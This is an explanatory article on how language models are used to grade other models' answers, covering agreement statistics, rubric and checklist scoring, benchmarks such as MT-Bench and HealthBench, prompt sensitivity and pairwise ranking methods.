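# How language models grade other models' answers: scoring methods and their weaknesses

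## How a language model grades an answer, and how the grading is checked

In LLM-as-a-judge, one large language model (LLM) grades text that another model has written. Developers use it to compare versions of a chatbot, and researchers use it to score benchmarks where a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The grading model, called the judge, receives a prompt with the question, the text to be graded (the candidate answer) and instructions about what counts as good. It returns a score, a label or a preference between two answers. To check whether the judge is reliable, researchers usually compare its verdicts with human labels, which are people's verdicts on the same answers.

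### Why judges came into use

A program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing letters. A question like "Who wrote Frankenstein, and when did it first appear?" is much harder to grade, because people can phrase a correct answer in many ways. For years the standard tools counted the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, which is taken as correct. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes answers that are too short. ROUGE does something similar for summaries. One common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

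Suppose the reference is "Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein, and it first appeared in London in 1818." An answer that copies this sentence but changes the date to 1816 is wrong, yet it shares 11 of its 12 words and eight of its nine four-word sequences with the reference. The correct answer "The novel by Mary Shelley came out in 1818" shares only four of its nine words and no four-word sequence. The most common version of BLEU combines the shares for sequences of one to four words by multiplication, so without smoothing the correct answer scores zero. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) still lists low scores for faithful paraphrases among the limits of these metrics.

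The problem was well known before chatbots worked well. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, compared word-overlap scores with human ratings of dialogue replies. On Twitter conversations, the best metric, a version of BLEU, had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. On technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric had a correlation significantly different from zero. Ratings from two groups of people had a correlation of about 0.95 with each other.

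Human grading avoids this but is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid people 20 dollars to judge 20 questions, or about 35 dollars an hour. They compared six models on 80 questions, which makes 1,200 pairs of answers. At that rate, one human judgment of every pair costs 1,200 dollars and takes about 34 hours. A developer might afford that once, but it is impractical for quickly testing each new version of a model.

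### What a judge is

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a formal definition:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the material under evaluation, $C$ is the context (mostly the prompt template), $\oplus$ combines the two into one input, $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the model's probability distribution over possible outputs, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting evaluation. The judge takes a prompt containing the task, the candidate answer, the criteria and, if the method needs one, a reference answer or a source (a document or search results to check against). It returns a score, a label or a preference.

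Because the model draws its output from a probability distribution, the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. A program also has to parse the verdict from the model's text. Zheng and colleagues asked for the verdict in double square brackets at the end. In one of their tests, GPT-4 always used this format, while Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, failed to use it in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt.

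The main methods differ in what goes into the prompt and what comes out:

| Method | What the judge receives besides the question | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | One candidate answer and a rubric (written criteria and score definitions) | A number or a category |
| Pairwise comparison | Two candidate answers | The better one, or a tie |
| Grading against a reference | A candidate answer and a reference answer | A score, or correct/incorrect |
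| Chain-of-thought scoring | Any of the inputs above, plus an instruction to reason in writing first | The reasoning, then the score |
| Claim splitting | One candidate answer | A list of claims, each a short statement that can be true or false |
| Source checking | One claim and a source | Supported or unsupported |

The Frankenstein answer with the wrong date shows how much the choice of method matters. The verdicts here illustrate what a competent judge might return.

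A pointwise score depends heavily on the rubric. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues uses a scale from 1 to 10 and lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. The answer is relevant, clear and right about the author, so a judge could reasonably give it a 7 even after noticing the wrong date. The same answer would fail under a rubric that doesn't allow any factual errors.

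In pairwise comparison, the result depends on the other answer. The answer that gives 1816 should lose to "The novel by Mary Shelley came out in 1818" but beat "Percy Shelley, 1820", even though its date is wrong in both cases. Judges can also favour the answer in a particular position (position bias) or the longer answer (length bias). Length bias could help the 1816 answer here, because it is longer than the correct one.

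With a reference answer in the prompt, the judge only has to compare 1816 with 1818 and doesn't have to supply the book's publication date itself. However, somebody must first write a correct reference.

In chain-of-thought scoring, the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score. If an answer says *Frankenstein* was published in 1816, the judge might write "Shelley began the novel in 1816, but it appeared in 1818, so the date is wrong", and then give a low score. This helps if the judge recalls the right date. If it takes 1816 from the answer instead, its reasoning will support the mistake.

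Claim splitting divides the answer into the claims "Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein", "Frankenstein first appeared in London" and "Frankenstein first appeared in 1816". The judge can then check each claim against a source, such as an encyclopedia entry. The first two claims pass and the third fails, which gives a score of two-thirds and shows that the error is in the date. The score measures faithfulness, meaning how well the source supports the answer. It doesn't measure truth, so if the encyclopedia misprinted the date as 1816, the wrong claim would pass.

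### Comparing verdicts with human labels

To find out whether a judge works, researchers collect human labels for a sample of candidate answers, run the judge on the same sample and measure how closely its verdicts match the labels. Most papers report exact match, a rank correlation or Cohen's kappa, and the three can lead to quite different conclusions about the same judge. The same sample can later help correct the judge's scores for its known errors.

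Exact match is the share of items on which the judge's verdict equals the human label. If a judge and a person both sort 200 answers into "safe" and "unsafe" and give the same label to 170, exact match is 85%.

Rank correlation measures whether the judge puts answers in the same order as people do. The most common version, Spearman's, replaces each score with its rank. If no scores tie, the formula is

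$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $d_i$ is the gap between the two ranks of answer $i$. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, used this measure on human ratings of news summaries. ROUGE-L reached an average correlation of 0.165 and a judge built on GPT-4 reached 0.514, which was a big step at the time, though far from a perfect ordering.

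Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores. A judge that marks every answer two points too low has a perfect rank correlation with the correct scores but an exact-match rate of zero. It could still be used to tell which of two systems is better, but it would be useless for enforcing a pass mark. Other correlation coefficients also ignore a constant shift. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, of which 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 made the top tier once the test also compared their kappa values with those of human annotators.

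Cohen's kappa starts from exact match and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is the exact-match rate. The chance agreement $p_e$ is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall label proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

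Two raters label 200 answers as safe or unsafe and agree on 85% of them. If each rater calls half of the answers safe, by chance they would both say "safe" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the answers and both say "unsafe" on another 0.25. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is then 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If each rater instead calls 90% of the answers safe, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

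| Out of 200 answers | Labels split evenly | 90% of labels "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "safe" | 85 | 165 |
| Both raters say "unsafe" | 85 | 5 |
| The raters disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Exact match | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The second judge is much worse because it caught only five of the 20 answers that the human rater flagged as unsafe. A judge that labeled every answer safe would have a higher exact match, at 90%, but its kappa would be zero.

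Both situations occur in real evaluations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI models, had six people check a judge's decisions about rubric violations. Exact match was 86.7% and kappa was 0.71, close to the first column. People agreed with each other on 88.9% of items, with a kappa of 0.76, so the judge agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their bounds, had results closer to the second column. Its judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation (File Read) and slightly below zero on two others. Those two were so rare that chance agreement was close to 1, and a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa down to about zero. The test contains too few of these violations to show whether the judge is good or bad at detecting them.

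Plain kappa, like exact match, treats a near miss on a scale as a complete miss. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance, so a 1 in place of a 5 is penalised 16 times as much as a 4 in place of a 5. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the human consensus exactly on only 66.7% of items on a five-level scale, but its weighted kappa was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of human experts.

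### The 2023 agreement experiment

Zheng and colleagues ran the experiment that did most to establish the practice of using language models as graders, though the experiment and the models in it are now dated. They built two collections of human preferences. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month.

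For MT-Bench, six models answered all 80 questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each compared pairs of answers on at least 20 questions, producing about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a pair counted as a tie if its two verdicts differed. Agreement here means the probability that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

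Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on the first part of the questions, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. On a sample of 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time. These results are the source of the often-repeated finding that a strong judge agrees with people in over 80% of cases, as often as people agree with each other.

Leaving out ties removes the hard cases, including every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, and keeps only 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties included, GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (66% against 63%). Agreement also depended on which models were compared, ranging from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. An average over six very unequal models therefore overstates how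 well GPT-4 would agree with people when judging close rivals. GPT-4 had other weaknesses too, such as accepting wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve itself.

The researchers point out that the 81% agreement between people may be too low a figure, so GPT-4's 85% agreement with people doesn't mean it was better than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. The researchers also compared individual people with the majority of human votes. Excluding ties, that agreement was 90%, which they treat as the upper limit for any judge. GPT-4 was five points below it.

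*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer judges against MT-Bench's human labels. Exact match ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, but kappa ranged from only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation, is too small to account for the gap. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one-third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. Ties are a more likely cause, because exact match leaves out the items that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them. The 2023 figures fit this explanation. With ties included, GPT-4's 66% agreement with people gives a kappa of roughly 0.49, and the 63% agreement between people gives roughly 0.45.

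If that is right, newer judges have had almost no room to improve on this test. GPT-4o, from 2024, has a kappa of 0.451, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, has 0.457. People disagree too much about these answers for a better judge to stand out, so a high score on MT-Bench is now little help in choosing a judge.

### Judges in current evaluations

Language models are also used as judges in health research, where mistakes matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, found 13 that reported how often these judges agreed with medical experts. Agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Ten studies reported kappa, with values from 0.59 to 0.88.

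*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used three language models to grade responses to users who show signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, so the jury did no better than its best member. Agreement varied widely by criterion, from 0.34 on whether a response embellishes to 0.97 on whether it fails to refer the user to help.

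*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses an automated grader to decide whether a model's response meets each criterion in a medical rubric. To validate the grader, three senior physicians independently judged responses to 159 items, three for each of 53 conditions, without seeing the grader's decisions. Because responses met fewer criteria than they missed, the main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Each F1 score is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives for that label. In the lopsided safety example above, F1 is 0.92 for "safe" and 0.25 for "unsafe", so macro-F1 is 0.58, well below the exact match of 85%, because the low score for "unsafe" counts as much as the high score for "safe".

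The benchmark also set a pass mark for its grader, whose macro-F1 had to either be at least the lower quartile of the physicians' values or have a 95% confidence interval that included their average. The second condition is rather generous, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes passing easier.

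## Direct scoring against a written rubric

In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one answer at a time. Each answer gets its own score, which suits a developer who wants to enforce a pass mark or track one system over several months. But the judge has no second answer to compare with, so the meaning of a 3 or a 4 has to come from the rubric or from the judge's own scoring tendencies.

### The parts of a judge prompt

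A prompt for the Frankenstein question might contain these parts, followed by the question and the candidate answer:

| Part | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Role | You are an impartial grader of answers about literature. |
| Task | Rate the answer below for accuracy. |
| Criteria | Accuracy means that names, places and dates are right. Ignore style and length. |
| Score definitions | 5: no errors. 3: the author is right but a detail is wrong. 1: the author is wrong. |
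| Examples | "Percy Shelley, 1820" gets a 1. |
| Output format | Reply with one digit from 1 to 5 and nothing else. |

The role description is probably the least important part of the judge prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) compared rephrased judge prompts that differed in features such as the role description and sentence structure. None of these features consistently raised agreement between models.

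The criteria matter more. The G-Eval prompt of Liu and colleagues covers one criterion at a time, and for coherence it explains in a few lines that a summary should be well organized and build up from sentence to sentence. Without the description, the average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.514 to 0.479. (G-Eval also has the model write its own evaluation steps, a form of chain-of-thought scoring.)

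Many prompts define their scores only loosely. G-Eval's coherence scale specifies only that 1 is the lowest score and 5 is the highest. A prompt reproduced in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) defines every level from 0 to 4, with a 3 for an answer that matches the reference apart from minor omissions. If a rubric defines only the ends of the scale, two judges can follow it and still disagree about what deserves a 3. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed prompts made judges' scores substantially more consistent.

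Graded examples can show the judge the boundaries between scores, but they don't always help. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tried them for grading summaries and found no gain in reliability or in agreement with people.

The output format lets a program find the score. G-Eval's prompt ends with a form containing the criterion's name and a blank, so the model's next output is the score. The program can also read the probabilities the model assigned to different scores.

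### From probabilities to a number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a judge gives probability 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to a score of 4 and 0.3 to a score of 5. Normally, the program samples from these probabilities, so the score is 4 half of the time and 3 or 5 otherwise. At temperature zero, a setting that makes the model pick the most probable token, the score is 4.

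Liu and colleagues proposed using the whole distribution instead. If the rubric allows the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the final score is their mean, weighted by probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i = 0.2 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 5 = 4.1$$

For another answer, the judge might give probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to scores of 3, 4 and 5. At temperature zero this answer also gets a 4, but its weighted score is 3.7. Weighted scoring was introduced to break such ties. In 2023, judges often gave nearly every answer the same digit, such as a 3 on a five-point scale, and they wrote whole numbers even when prompted for decimals.

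On news summaries, weighting raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers estimated them roughly by running it 20 times per item and counting how often each score came up. With the probabilities in the first example, the mean of 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.16, which is too large to distinguish a 4.1 from a 4.0.

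These models are no longer used, but the method is. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to a scale from 0 to 100, where a judge that gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40% produces a score of 34. The formula works only if the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to one. If a tenth of the probability goes to tokens that aren't scores, the result is about a tenth too low, unless the program divides the result by the total probability of the allowed scores.

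Weighting scores by their probability does little to separate answers when the judge puts nearly all the probability on the same score for each. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which made it hard to tell good answers from bad ones. If a judge gives a 4 with 98% probability to both answers, both weighted scores will be close to 4.

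### Checklist rubrics and HealthBench

Asking the judge many narrow questions instead of one broad one also gives finer scores. A checklist rubric lists yes-or-no criteria, each worth some number of points, and the judge only decides whether the answer meets each one.

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on medical conversations. It contains 5,000 of them, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

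*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a negative criterion describes something the answer should not do.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. Let $w_{ij}$ be the points for criterion $j$ of conversation $i$, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The score for the conversation is

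$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j z_{ij}\, w_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij}, 0)}$$

The numerator adds up the points of all criteria that the answer meets, including the negative ones. The denominator counts only the positive points, so it is the highest total that an answer could reach. Here is an invented rubric for a question about chest pain, with two candidate answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
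|---|---|---|---|
| Advises emergency care at once | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +6 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a drug without asking about allergies | −8 | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | 6/20 = 0.30 | −4/20 = −0.20 |

Without the drug recommendation, answer A would have scored 14/20, or 0.70. Answer B scores −0.20, and papers differ in how they handle negative scores. The procedure above averages the scores over all conversations and clips only the mean to the range from 0 to 1, which would give 0.05 for A and B. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each answer's score first, so B's score becomes 0 and the mean is 0.15. Clipping each answer hides how harmful the worst answers are, and it means that scores from the two procedures can't be compared.

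Long answers have an advantage on a checklist because they have more chances to mention what the criteria require. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, adjusts scores for response length before averaging them.

HealthBench's standard judge is GPT-4.1, which grades each criterion in a separate request. To check such judges, physicians decided whether responses met 34 "consensus" criteria, which many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 items. Macro-F1 over the labels "met" and "not met" measures how well the judge agrees with every physician who graded an item, and how well each physician agrees with the others who graded it.

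*MeditronFO* (2026) ran this test on Gemma-4-31B, an open model, and found that it agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.698 against 0.672). But its scores were not interchangeable with GPT-4.1's. Gemma scored gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 6.9 points above OpenAI's own figure on the full benchmark and 6.4 points below it on the consensus criteria. A smaller judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored it 16.3 points above OpenAI's figure on the full benchmark. Because the offsets change direction, no single correction can remove them, so the researchers compare only models graded by the same judge.

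The physician test also leaves out most of the criteria these judges apply. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, 85% of the criteria were each written for a single conversation. The physician test covers only the 34 shared criteria, so a good result on it is only indirect evidence that a judge applies the conversation-specific ones correctly.

### Checklists against a single score

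The usual argument for checklists is that a narrow question leaves less room for interpretation than a scale from 1 to 10. Checklists do make judges agree more. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions, replacing free scores on a few broad dimensions with a fixed checklist raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82.

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to score 16 models on 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese. When each judge gave one overall score from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most gave only seven of the 16 models the same rank. With yes-or-no criteria, that number rose to 14. It reached 16 after the researchers removed about a third of the criteria, such as those that every model passed or every model failed.

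The last step deserves some caution because the researchers used the same judges and models to choose which criteria to remove and then to measure agreement. They also report that the filtering widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%. Most of that increase may come from dividing the same differences by fewer criteria, which would have widened the gaps by 54% if the removed criteria had done nothing to separate the models.

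Judges that agree with each other may still disagree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) split rubrics into smaller criteria and clarified them without using human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other, but not with humans.

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) measured how often several methods of grading AI agents' work agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts. A checklist written for the specific task agreed with people 73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a single overall score and 56.9% for a generic checklist. Splitting the judgment into small questions therefore helped only when the questions fitted the task.

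Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, separated the format of a rubric from its content. They built 12 artificial cloud-computing systems with known security problems and had a judge grade reports about them, of which 24 were correct and 48 contained one planted flaw. A report passed only if it met every criterion. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the same criteria as a checklist, as a paragraph to apply as a whole, or as a list with a score from 1 to 5 for each:

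| Correct reports that passed | Checklist | Paragraph | Scores from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six criteria written by hand | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve criteria written by a model | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Every version of the rubric caught all the flawed reports. Whether the rubric was usable depended on the choice of criteria and hardly at all on the format. Without any criteria, Sonnet passed every correct report but also every report that had missed a security problem, because its prompt had no instruction to check for completeness.

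Format mattered more on a second dataset, where people had marked which answers were faithful to their sources. When ten general criteria were written as a checklist, 41% of the faithful answers passed, compared with 75% when the criteria were written as a paragraph. Much of this gap comes from requiring an answer to meet every item on the checklist. If each of ten criteria independently fails 5% of good answers by mistake, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the good answers pass. A points system like HealthBench's reduces this problem, because an answer wrongly marked "not met" on one criterion loses only that criterion's points.

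The quality of the judge can matter too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used rubrics to compare expert human writing with writing by a model, and weak judges missed a difference that stronger judges detected. A likely reason is that judging the quality of a paragraph is harder than checking whether a report mentions an exposed storage folder, which any current model can do easily.

### Rubrics written by models

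Writing thousands of criteria by hand takes a lot of work, so developers often have a model do it. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the baseline prompt has the model identify the type of task and its constraints, sketch what a strong answer would need, and then write four to seven questions that a judge can check independently. The model doesn't see any candidate answers.

Rubrics written by models are still worse than those written by humans. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with their own rubrics than with rubrics from human annotators, and that more computation at grading time did not close the gap. *RubricRAG* (2026) scored the same answers with both kinds of rubric, and the two sets of scores had correlations of only 0.331 to 0.545. The best results came when the model was shown human-written rubrics for similar questions.

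Nearly all the model-written criteria that failed correct security reports required something outside the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem. A developer could easily miss these errors, because test sets often consist mostly of flawed answers. One generated rubric passed 5.6% of correct reports and rejected 98.6% of flawed ones, so its accuracy is 89% on a set where nine in ten reports are flawed. On a balanced set, its accuracy is 52%, about the same as guessing.

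Having a model review the rubric made grading less accurate. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models look for gaps and ambiguities in the hand-written criteria, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Another rubric included a criterion learned from human labels that failed reports for leaving out any real risk. The reviewing model deleted it as vague, and the share of unexpected omissions the rubric caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

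To measure how useful each criterion was, the researchers divided the credit or blame for each failed report equally among the criteria that failed it. If three criteria fail a report, each gets a third of the credit if the report is flawed, or a third of the blame if it is correct. This equal split is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a result among those who produced it. The reviews mostly deleted useful criteria. Of the 186 they deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other criterion caught, and only two had wrongly failed a correct report.

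### Changes in wording and scale

A judge's score can change when someone rewrites the prompt without changing its meaning. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. One pair of prompts, for example, differs in whether it calls a statement "factually correct" or "accurate". Their Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items on which judge $j$ gives the same verdict under both wordings:

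$$JSS = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(p,\,p') \in P} \delta\big(j(p),\, j(p')\big)$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompt pairs, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two verdicts are equal and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means that rewording never changed a verdict, though the verdicts may still be wrong.

A judge can also disagree with itself on an identical prompt, so the researchers repeated each prompt unchanged and measured how much lower agreement was when the wording changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its coherence score for 99.8% of summaries when the prompt stayed the same and for 79.2% when it was reworded, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. The average drop across judges was 18.1 percentage points for coherence on a five-point scale and 5.7 for yes-or-no questions about facts. On two tasks with pairwise comparison, the drop was 3 to 5 percentage points.

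Much of the difference comes from the scale. Merging the coherence scores into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3) reduced the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most changes were also small, usually to an adjacent score. A developer who averages hundreds of scores may hardly notice them, but they matter for a single answer near a pass mark.

*JudgeSense* includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that its paired prompts mean the same thing. Subasic and colleagues did check this, and also gave the reworded instructions to people. They tested five models with five wordings of each prompt and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. With reworded prompts, it averaged 0.40 in the detailed results, though the paper's text gives 0.24. People working from the same reworded instructions reached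 0.80.

Wording changed the judge's correlation with human ratings by no more than 0.02 on three datasets, but model rankings were less stable. When the researchers ranked four models with the same judge under all five wordings, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings on one question-answering task, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. On one dialogue task, the ranking never changed. Averaging the scores from all five wordings is a fairly good remedy, though it takes five times as many judge calls. On the dataset where it helped most, it raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.54. Some of that gain may come from asking five times rather than from varying the wording, since the researchers didn't compare it with five runs of one prompt.

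No scale works best everywhere. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* found that moving from three points to five made judges modestly more reliable on dialogue, but seven points brought no consistent further gain and sometimes made them less reliable. Pass marks also transfer poorly between judges. When Asgari and colleagues gave three Claude models the same generic five-point scale and required a 5 to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

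### Different scores on repeated runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier studied test-retest reliability, or how consistently a judge grades the same items across repeated runs. They ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8. When judging whether a summary was consistent with its article, Llama 3.1 reached 0.33, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.63 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.79. On five-point scales, reliability depended heavily on the criterion. DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly stable on coherence but very unstable on fluency.

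Repeated runs can also improve the result. The researchers compared one run, a majority vote of three runs, and one run with sampling turned off. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones:

| Judge | One run, average | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
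| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The paper's conclusion that turning off sampling hurts performance rests on weak evidence, because none of the drops is larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. The gain from voting is more convincing, at 1.2 to 2.5 points, but voting triples the cost.

Newer judges are not always more consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran nearly all of their judges at temperature zero, which should remove most of the randomness. In a third of the combinations of judge and task, the judge repeated at least 99% of its verdicts. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, both recent models, gave the same coherence score only 67% of the time. Such judges can look more robust to rewording than they are, because their agreement is already so low that rewording can't reduce it much. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the rewording result for any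 judge that repeats fewer than 90% of its verdicts.

### Criteria that blur together

A rubric may have separate scores for grammar, structure and content, but a judge model's favorable overall judgment of an essay may raise all three. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It is hard to measure because good essays often really are good in several ways at once.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimated the halo effect, measured as how closely scores on different criteria stay linked after a statistical model has accounted for essay quality. The judges' halo effect appeared larger than people's in an initial comparison where the two groups had used different scoring schemes, but smaller when both used the same scheme. On one set of student essays, the judges' median was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge's estimate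 exceeded the higher human estimate on either set. The estimates depend heavily on the statistical model, and the researchers warn against comparing them across studies.

Grading each criterion in a separate request, as HealthBench does, keeps the judge's verdict on one criterion from influencing the next and prevents the order of the criteria from affecting the result. The judge still reads the whole answer each time, so a general impression can affect every verdict. Separate requests are also expensive. *Prosa* started with about 13 criteria per chat, so it put the whole list into one prompt instead of making about 13 requests for every answer.

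## Choosing the better of two answers

Pairwise comparison needs no score definitions, because the judge only has to decide which of two candidate answers is better.

### The prompt and the tie option

A pairwise prompt usually contains the question, the two answers under neutral labels such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", criteria, and the list of allowed verdicts. Many prompts allow a tie. With some prompts, the model also rates how strong the preference is.

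A judge that isn't allowed to declare a tie has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. When ties are allowed, judges differ greatly in how often they declare them. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the prompt offered an "Equal" option, the judges chose it in 0% to 26% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. A high tie rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the answers were equally good.

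### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary of many verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, usually with a tie counted as half a win. Win rates are fair if all models face the same opponents. Comparing every model with every other requires $n(n-1)/2$ pairings for $n$ models, which is 15 for six models but 4,950 for a hundred. Some benchmarks therefore compare each model only with a fixed baseline.

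If models face different opponents, a model can reach a high win rate by beating weak ones. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, corrects for this. It gives each model $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Suppose X beats Y in 75 of 100 comparisons, Y beats Z in 75 of 100, and W beats Z in 80 of 100:

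| Model | Opponents | Win rate | Bradley-Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Z | 80% | 4 |
| X | Y | 75% | 9 |
| Y | X and Z | 50% | 3 |
| Z | Y and W | 22.5% | 1 |

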